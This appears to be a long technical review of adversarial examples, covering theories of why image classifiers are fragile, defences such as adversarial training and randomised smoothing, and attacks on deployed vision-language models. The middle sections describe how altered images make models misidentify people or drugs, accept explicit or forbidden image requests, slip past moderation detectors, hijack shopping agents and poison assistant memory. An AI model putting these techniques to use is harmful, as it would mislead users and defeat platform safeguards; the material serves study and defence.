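Another line of work holds that any classifier would have adversarial examples, whatever it had learned. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The data were random points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task was to identify which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, a network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

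The reason is that almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. A patch of errors around one pole must therefore reach nearly to the equator before it covers even 1% of the surface, and by then it is close to almost everything. If a classifier is right on a fraction *p* of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

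Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability *p*. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only a little more than doubles its safety margin.

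The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues found one. A network whose design suited the task learned the exact boundary when it had unlimited data. When they trained the same design on a million points, more than half of its 500 internal coefficients were outside the correct range. This second network had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion.

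Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance *ε*, with probability at least

1 − *U* · exp(−2π*ε*²) / (2π*ε*).

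*U* is the highest density that the class reaches, and it equals 1 when the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, *U* is 2, and the probability is 99.94% when *ε* = 1. In a 224 by 224 image, a distance of 1 amounts to less than one colour step per value.

The formula's guarantee depends on *U*, which is very large for photographs because they are not spread evenly over the cube. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the cube looks like television static. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the images of a class fill only a tenth of the range in each of the 150,528 directions. They then occupy 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube, *U* is at least 10¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the formula guarantees nothing until *ε* reaches about 235. A plain grey picture lies within 194 of every image in the cube, so an attacker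 with that budget could replace any photograph with plain grey.

The formula is also weak for the budgets researchers use most often. With a limit of 8/255 on each value, it gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version for classes that take up a small part of the cube, but it still requires a density that isn't too concentrated.

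Shafahi and colleagues use a broad definition of an adversarial example, which includes any nearby image that the classifier labels differently, even if that image does belong to the other class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes their results from others that require the nearby image to be misclassified. Under the broader definition, even a perfect classifier can have "adversarial examples" wherever two classes meet.

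The theorem covers every way of assigning labels to images, including a person's. If its conditions held for photographs at small budgets, a barely visible change could turn most photographs into images that people would label differently. Everyday experience gives no sign of this, so the conditions probably fail. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes this family of results as applying to regions of non-negligible size under a uniform distribution, but photographs occupy a negligible part of the cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Shafahi and colleagues themselves regard the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, as the main cause.

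### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile evidence predicts the label, a model that ignores it may lose accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) formalized this with a simple model of a classification task. Each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label, say, 95% of the time. It also has many weak features. With 10,000 of them, each could be a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the label.

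A single weak feature is barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.87% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on them. An attacker who can shift every value by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 in the right direction to 0.03 in the wrong one, and the classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

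No way of combining the features avoids this problem. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so a classifier that relies on them for clean data must also rely on them when they indicate the wrong label. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, a classifier with a clean error rate of *δ* has an accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*) under attack. With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of clean examples right can get at most 19% right under attack.

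The result holds only if the strong feature sometimes fails to match the label. If it always matched, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust. Photographs may be closer to this second case, because people labelled them by looking, and small changes seldom alter what people see. If so, at least one way of labelling photographs is both accurate and fairly robust, although a network may not learn it from the available data.

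Ilyas and colleagues describe a related task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Training against attacks finds the robust classifier. They also discuss an earlier task, constructed by Schmidt and colleagues, in which a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. This suggests that networks trained to resist attacks may lose accuracy partly because they have too little data.

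### Crowded representations

Superposition is a possible account of what happens inside the network when an attack works, which the explanations above don't describe. Researchers who study network internals often model a concept, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of numbers that a layer produces. A layer that produces 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. But any one picture contains few of the concepts that a network can represent, so the network can fit in many more directions if they overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

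The overlap causes interference. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "deer" by 0.1. If an attacker raises each feature by 0.05, the reading for "deer" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25, although nothing deer-like was added to the picture. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features in a combination that adds up this way, but an attacker can search for such a combination.

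Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Such networks pack in more features when the features rarely occur together, so the researchers controlled the packing by varying how often features occurred. Vulnerability generally rose with packing, except for one marked dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training on attacked inputs made the networks pack in fewer features.

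For a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. Nobody can count the features in such a network, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first one's internal signals from a small number of active features. The autoencoder rebuilt the signals better for versions of ResNet18 that others had hardened against attack, as expected if those versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation for the improvement, but it is far from a direct measurement of superposition.

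Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks from the overlaps between a network's features. In a linear network that squeezes evidence for many classes through a narrow layer, they used these overlaps to calculate the most damaging change to an input. The changes PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. The researchers then found the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers, most of which they had deliberately given a narrow layer.

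They call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The linear model that Goodfellow's group trained to tell 3s from 7s shows why it isn't necessary. The model computed a single score and had no recoverable separate features, yet the fast gradient sign method fooled it almost every time.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work to non-robust features. Elimadi gave the same kind of artificial network 30 large-amplitude features and 70 small-amplitude ones, and counted the small ones as non-robust because an attack can swamp them more easily. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four settings tested, which reduced the need to pack features together. Ordinary training dropped none at two of the settings.

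The result fits both theories, but the experiment's design made it likely. The large features have 30 times the amplitude of the small ones, so losing a small feature adds only 1/900 as much squared error on clean data as losing a large one. A network under pressure to drop features therefore loses little by dropping the small ones, but in photographs, non-robust features can contribute substantially to accuracy. Elimadi also tested only settings in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features, and left real networks to future work.

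### Whether people share the weakness

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs by up to 32 colour steps to fool ten image networks at once. They then showed the photographs to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The alterations made volunteers choose the attacker's label more often. The same pattern had less effect when it was added upside down, so noise alone does not explain the result.

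Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure and used much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps.

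The experiments suggest that some of the patterns networks use also affect human vision, which fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues better than the view that adversarial patterns are always meaningless to people. But neither experiment shows people mistaking one clearly visible object for another, as networks do. A forced choice between two labels can reveal a slight leaning that would never change what somebody calls the picture. The experiments also probably do not show the worst case for people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so the researchers computed the changes on artificial networks and relied on transfer.

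### Which explanations would rule out a cure

Several of these explanations can be true together. Tsipras and colleagues' task is a small-scale example of non-robust features, and Nakkiran's bugs can exist alongside such features in the same network. Superposition concerns how a network stores its features, whether or not they are robust. The one real conflict is over the mislabelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues infer that the added patterns also occur in real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the patterns only trigger useful features through interference, and that a new network can learn from the combination. They do not test this in their ResNet18 experiments.

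Only the geometric theorems would apply to every possible classifier, and their conditions do not seem to hold for photographs at the perturbation sizes that matter. Tsipras's result would make fragility unavoidable for a model with the highest possible accuracy, but only where the robust evidence is not enough to determine the label. Better data and training can remedy overfitting. If superposition is the main cause, a network could become more robust by representing fewer features or by growing larger. So no known proof rules out a model that classifies ordinary photographs as robustly as people do, though such a model may need more data or capacity, or may have to be somewhat less accurate.

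## Altered images against vision-language models in use

People now ask vision-language models whether a news photograph is real, which of two watches to buy and whether a mushroom is safe to eat. The altered watch photo comes from a study of such uses, published in May 2026 by Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They tested what an attacker can achieve against widely used models by transfer alone. They call the attack "AI authority laundering", because readers who would doubt a claim from a stranger receive it as the judgement of a system they trust.

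### The model, the adversary and the observer

The study describes three parties. The model receives a picture and a question. The adversary controls the picture and sometimes the question too. The observer is whoever sees the exchange or deals with its results, such as a reader of a chatbot's reply on a social network or an auditor who later checks a shop's listings. The attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the adversary and the picture looks to the observer the way the adversary wants, so a picture that fools the model but looks obviously doctored to a reader fails.

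An attacker can exploit readers' trust in what the model says, or platforms' assumption that a picture is acceptable if the model processes it without refusing. In the second case, the attacker wants the audience to recognise forbidden content that the model fails to detect.

To find the limits of the attack, the researchers imagine an ideal attacker who can choose separately what the observer sees and what the model sees. A real attacker has to use one altered file for both, and so cannot achieve anything that the ideal one cannot.

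Suppose the attacker wants Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, to spread a rumour that Elon Musk has died. If an ordinary user asks who died today, even the ideal attacker fails, because Grok can look up the news and no picture would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer. An attacker who also controls the question can succeed. The attacker posts an image that people see as a headline about the death of a famous billionaire but the model processes as a photograph of Musk, and asks, "Who is it?" The model correctly answers that it is Musk. Anyone who reads this under the headline will conclude that Musk is dead, although the answer doesn't mention a death.

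### What the altered images achieved

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' larger tests. To approximate the ideal attacker, they used the same attack on public CLIP encoders as for the watch and chose the pairs of pictures by hand.

| What the model had to do for a success | Altered images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call a real historical event fake | 8, each tried 5 times | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 100%, Grok 4.2 97.5%, GPT 5.4 67.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 47.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 37.5% |
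| Give a public figure the name of a chosen other person | 90 | Grok 4.2 54.4%, Qwen 3.6 Plus 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick 35.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.2% |
| Agree to redraw an explicit image altered towards a doll | 50 | Grok Imagine Image Pro 100%, GPT 5.4 Image 2 96%, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 94% |
| Agree to redraw an explicit image altered towards a teddy bear | 50 | GPT 5.4 Image 2 92%, Grok Imagine Image Pro 84%, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 70% |
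| Agree to remove clothing in a picture of a woman, which it otherwise did only for men | 100 | Grok Imagine Image Pro 81% |
| Agree to make a new picture of a protected public figure | 100 | Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 86% |

In the last four rows, a success means that the model accepted a request it had refused for every unaltered picture. An accepted request does not always produce the picture the attacker wanted. For the explicit images, the researchers checked by hand that the cartoons kept the explicit content. For the public figures, they checked a 15% sample, in which most pictures showed the intended person exactly but others only resembled them, so the share of convincing forgeries is below 86%.

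A model that mistakes a celebrity for a stranger still draws the celebrity. The researchers suggest this happens because the part of the system that judges the request relies on the altered vector, while the part that draws uses the visible content of the picture. They inferred this from the outputs, since they could not inspect the systems. Two separate commercial detectors flagged the original explicit images with average confidence above 98%, but classified the altered versions as neutral.

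The attack works less well on pictures that contain prominent text, because these models read text well. The researchers needed four times their usual budget to pass off a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, as a prenatal supplement. Five models then called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photograph failed against every model, but altering the whole screenshot worked unless the question directed the model to the text.

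Long answers can also expose the attack. Grok recommended a worn-out pair of unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which might puzzle a buyer looking at the picture. An attacker who controls the question can ask for a single sentence to reduce this risk.

Smaller budgets sharply reduced success on the portraits, and at 4/255 the models almost never gave the attacker's chosen name. The same budget was enough in a simpler case, where the researchers altered a picture of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of candy. Most of the models had preferred the Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung, but chose the Samsung after the change.

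### Why training for honesty does not help

This attack relies on developers training models to tell the truth and refuse harmful requests, because the attacker needs people to trust the model's answers. In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, so that a model would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. Grok said it was safe to eat, which is true of oyster mushrooms. As with the watch, the model answered honestly but misidentified what was in the picture.

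A rule can still help if it applies no matter what the model recognises. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name anyone in the portraits, so the researchers left them out of that test. But when shown an altered screenshot of an article on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Musk in every attempt, even though the text gave Ahn's name.

Letting a vision-language model search the web may not help, because altered images can also fool image search engines. An altered photograph of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Elon Musk.

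### Images that make a model misbehave

Other attackers want the model to break its rules or carry out a command. Jain and colleagues classify attacks by their aim. Of the 65 works they characterise in full, 20 concern attacks on the correctness of the output, 21 on its safety and 14 on the control of the model's behaviour.

To hijack a model, the attacker chooses some text *z*, such as a command or the start of a forbidden answer, and looks for the change *δ* that solves

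maximise log *P*(*z* | *x* + *δ*, *q*) subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*,

where *q* is the question that accompanies the picture. The gradient now has to pass through the language model as well as the vision encoder, so the attacker needs the weights of both. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues and Luke Bailey and colleagues published attacks of this kind in 2023, and Bailey's group called theirs "image hijacks".

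A group that included Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda used an altered image to get around safety training. According to *When Images Fool AI Models* in Communications of the ACM, they altered a picture of a panda to make derogatory statements about gender and race more likely. They gave the picture to three open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, and followed it with harmful questions. The picture weakened the models' safeguards more broadly than the group had expected, and made them more likely to answer questions about how to commit murder, which the group had not optimised for.

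The article implies that one picture worked on all three models, which would be successful transfer. Later work had less success. Zhang and colleagues call the transfer of such images unreliable, citing three studies, including Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 paper *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised pictures on web pages to make an agent's model output a command to click on the attacker's item, then tested the pictures on other models. The pictures still worked in 81.2% to 93.5% of attacked steps on close relatives of the original model, such as its next version, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% on models with a different architecture. They made the attacker's command more likely on every model tested, but on those with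 a different architecture the increase was usually too small to change the click.

The comparison with the laundering study is uncontrolled. Han and colleagues computed each picture on a single model, whereas Zhang and colleagues used several encoders at once, which usually improves transfer. Han's group also needed an exact command, while an attack meant to sell a watch often needs only to create a false impression. But Han's group allowed changes twice as large.

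A likely reason for the difference is that separately trained encoders represent visible things in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues started from a random image and optimised it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result showed fragments of the words and a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette. When asked to make a new image from it, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. A command such as "click on item 3" doesn't describe anything with a comparable visual form. How a model gets from image vectors to those words probably depends more on how its developers connected and trained its parts.

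### Agents that browse and buy

An agent that misreads an image acts on the mistake, but an attacker usually controls only a small part of what the agent sees. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 attack tasks built on VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can change each colour value in one of their own pictures by up to 16/256, and the picture takes up less than 5% of the page's pixels. The attacker might want the agent to add a certain product to the cart or post a comment, and a script checks whether it did so. The researchers used tasks that an agent could complete without interference. They started each run on the page with the altered picture, so the success rates apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's page.

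The highest attack success rate was 67%, against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. This agent used a small open captioning model to describe each picture for the main model. The attacker had the captioning model's weights and could make it write false descriptions or instructions. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was harder to mislead in the same arrangement. The attacker's text got into 92% of the captions, but the attack succeeded in only 31% of tasks.

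Success fell further when the attacker had no access to the weights of any part of the agent and had to use public CLIP encoders. The success rate was 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when it used the screenshot without captions. Typing instructions into the product description worked in 40% of tasks. In a separate simulation, images altered with the CLIP method worked better when they filled more of the screenshot and worse when nearby text described the real product.

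Wu and colleagues also tested whether extra reasoning steps make an agent safer. In one design, a second model, the evaluator, reviews the agent's attempt and can send it back with written criticism. In another, the agent proposes several actions and a value function scores them. The tests used GPT-4o with the open captioner, where the success rate was 31% without either addition.

| Added component | Only the main model receives false captions | Both receive false captions | Only the added component receives false captions |
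|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A reviewer with accurate captions blocks some of the attacker's actions, while one with false captions approves more of them. It may also reject correct work, so the agent tries again with misleading advice. An added component that looks at the same page will often receive the same altered picture, so the middle column is the more realistic case. The increases are modest, though, since the rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks out of 200.

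Checking captions against the pictures helped more. When GPT-4o described each picture separately and overrode captions that didn't match, the captioner attack almost stopped working. This check takes many more model calls, and an attacker can target it too. With the CLIP method, 38% of GPT-4o's captions contained the attacker's content.

An attacker with access to the entire agent can do much better. Han and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and the agent's code but can change only one picture on the page. Such agents write out their reasoning and then a short command, and the software passes on only the command. Optimising the picture for the command alone cut the target text from an average of 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The researchers also varied the neighbouring items and the picture's position while computing the change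 to the picture, so that the attack would still work when the site rearranged the page.

They counted a success only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item when the agent would otherwise have chosen another. They let one of the agents run its tasks to the end, and it bought or booked the attacker's item in 86.9% of runs. They also tried a version of Wu's attack, which succeeded in 9% to 16% of steps, but on different agents and models.

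A developer who builds an agent on a downloadable model gives attackers the access to its weights that this method requires. If the weights are secret, attackers can expect the much lower success rates that Han and colleagues found for transfer between model families.

Compressing the pictures, a simple defence, still left the attack with a 75.2% success rate. Another simple defence gave the items on the page random labels so that the attacker could not aim for a particular command. This cut the attack's success rate in the shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents handled the labels poorly and completed only 15.9% of tasks correctly even without an attack.

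### False memories

Some assistants store the pictures that users share and look them up in later conversations, so one altered picture can mislead the assistant long after the user shared it. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque tested this on five memory systems in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026). In their example, an assistant keeps a record of meals, and a false memory that a meal was free of an allergen could lead to dangerous advice.

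The attacker alters the picture before the assistant stores it, for example through a compromised image host or a malicious component in an app. The researchers computed the changes using three public CLIP models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and left the text unchanged. In what they call poisoning, the user has already described the pictured event in words. In injection, the picture is about a new topic, and the message sent with it gives no hint of what it shows.

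With GPT-4o as the main model, poisoning succeeded in 61.6% of cases on average, and injection in just over 58%. Poisoning counted as successful if the answer reflected the attacker's picture, and injection if the answer contained the planted claim. The loss of correct answers from poisoning was much smaller, about 17%, partly because GPT-4o could often answer from the stored text. All the injection rates for GPT-4o are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 questions per system, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain.

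In a test with a smaller model, blurring the pictures before the assistant described them reduced the injection rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. The attacker had not prepared for either defense, so the test did not measure how well they work against adaptive attacks. Using a language model to check each caption before storage made no difference, because the false captions were fluent and plausible.

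### Whether attackers have easier means

Many security researchers have doubted that anybody would bother with these attacks, since somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign. Zhang and colleagues cite Catherine Olsson, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr as having questioned the practical value of such research between 2019 and 2021. Tramèr also co-wrote the laundering study, which argues that this objection no longer holds for models that people treat as authorities.

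The experiments on agents partly support the critics. Typed instructions worked better against GPT-4o than any altered picture, and fake reviews, which required no computation, misled shopping models. Panda told Communications of the ACM that changing pixels is easier than finding words with the same effect. That may be true for an attacker who has the model's weights, but Wu's results suggest the opposite for one who does not.

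An attacker needs to hide the change to a picture only if somebody else will look at it and might object. If an agent shops unattended and nobody checks the listing, the seller can use a garish pattern or upload a photograph of a better watch. A limit of 8/255 then makes the attack harder than it has to be. In the memory experiments, Bouzidi and colleagues also stored the target pictures themselves, undisguised, and the average success rate for injection was the same. The altered version is therefore useful only if the user might look at the stored picture.

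Hiding the alteration matters more for a seller who expects an inspection. A photograph of a Rolex in a listing for a $50 watch is plain evidence of fraud, but a slightly noisy photograph of the watch actually for sale could be an ordinary upload. Hiding it also matters when readers see a news photograph beside the model's verdict, because an attacker who wants to discredit a genuine photograph has to leave it recognisable.

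Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even small alterations can leave faint shapes that an attentive person may notice at high resolution. In one test, three commercial models said that an original portrait and its altered copy showed different people. When the researchers then asked which picture had been manipulated, all three picked the right one because of its visible noise. Some people will therefore notice the changes, but a fraudster or someone spreading rumours needs to fool only part of the audience.

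Content moderation gives attackers the clearest reason to alter an image rather than replace it. Someone who wants to spread a forbidden picture has to get it past the model while keeping it recognisable to the audience.

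## Making image recognition harder to fool

Most defences against altered images have failed when attackers knew how they worked. The main exception is adversarial training, in which a developer alters images to fool a network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for them. Researchers have studied this mainly on image classifiers, because a fixed list of labels makes it easy to tell when a network is wrong.

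### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The minimum outside is the developer's. Mądry and his co-authors proposed solving the two in alternation:

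1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered images changes with each weight.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, keeping the original labels.
5. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch. The attack has to start afresh each time, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

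An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ten steps of PGD add ten more of each, so adversarial training with ten steps needs about eleven times as much computing. A one-step attack only doubles the computing, and at small perturbation budgets it works almost as well. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was 23.8% with ten-step training and 22.7% with a one-step method. At 32/255, it was 4.1% with ten-step training and 0% with the one-step method.

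Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. It falls quickly as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the small network with ten-step training had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Guessing would give 10%.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a model is robust, because PGD may miss the worst change to an image during training and again when the trained model is tested.

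### Defences that only hid the gradient

PGD relies on the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the network more robust. Suppose software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. Moving a value from 120 to 121 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a value from 111 to 113 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128, so changes as small as before may still cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then restore it to test the resulting image.

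This is called gradient masking. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner catalogued the problem in 2018 and broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Designers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues still broke many of them with new attacks fitted to each defence.

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their results are hard to compare, so in 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image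 counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and measured a lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. The leaderboard that grew out of this work, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 45 defended networks in late 2020, four of which had a robust accuracy below 2%.

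The leaderboard generally excludes networks with no usable gradient, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Even for the networks the leaderboard accepts, AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Talluri cites a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

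### What the best networks achieve

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 hardened networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from the leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench*.

| Test | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
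| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in November 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in May 2026 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best in *VanillaBench* | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in *VanillaBench* | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Bunzel and the leaderboard differ on the best CIFAR-10 network. Bunzel names one that uses a method called MeanSparse, with a robust accuracy of 75.3%. The leaderboard lists the same network at 73.1% and ranks one by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the Bartoldson network first. Bunzel's chart captions put the top of the CIFAR-10 range at 64%, but 17 networks in the leaderboard's table exceed that.

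On an easier CIFAR-10 test, which limits the L2 size of the change to 0.5, Bunzel reports 87.3% for a MeanSparse network, but the leaderboard's top score is 85.0%. The best CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* use MeanSparse too, so their scores may also be about two points too high.

Hardening still lowers accuracy on clean images, meaning those nobody has altered. The best hardened CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.7% of them correctly, while the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, so the hardened network makes about 13 times as many mistakes. The ordinary network in the table reaches only 94.8% because it is an old design. On ImageNet, the best hardened network is 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

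Part of this gap exists because researchers often harden older designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or a similar design, the gap averaged 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For more than half of the CIFAR networks, he had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data. Their curves levelled off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off at about the same point, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture showed. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a small change can erase important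 detail. If the estimate is right, 100% is not a sensible target, and the best network is about 16 points short of human accuracy. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius, can alter the model's answer. Unlike a robust accuracy figure, it holds against any attack within that radius, including those not yet invented.

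Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to get one for large networks. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, state the result that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If *p* is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

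*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the sphere example earlier.

With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, if *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64.

The proof works because altering the image only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change. In the worst case, a change of length *d* lowers the winning label's share from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The share cannot fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it applies to a network of any size.

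The certified radius is small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. A change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of

√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2,

which is 19 times the certified radius of 0.64. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.64 moves each value by less than half a colour step.

More noise gives a larger radius, but only up to a point. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, that only supports a *p* of at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 3.2 times *σ*. A radius of 12.2 would then need a *σ* of about 3.8, and noise nearly four times as large as the whole range from black to full brightness would leave almost nothing of the picture to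 recognise.

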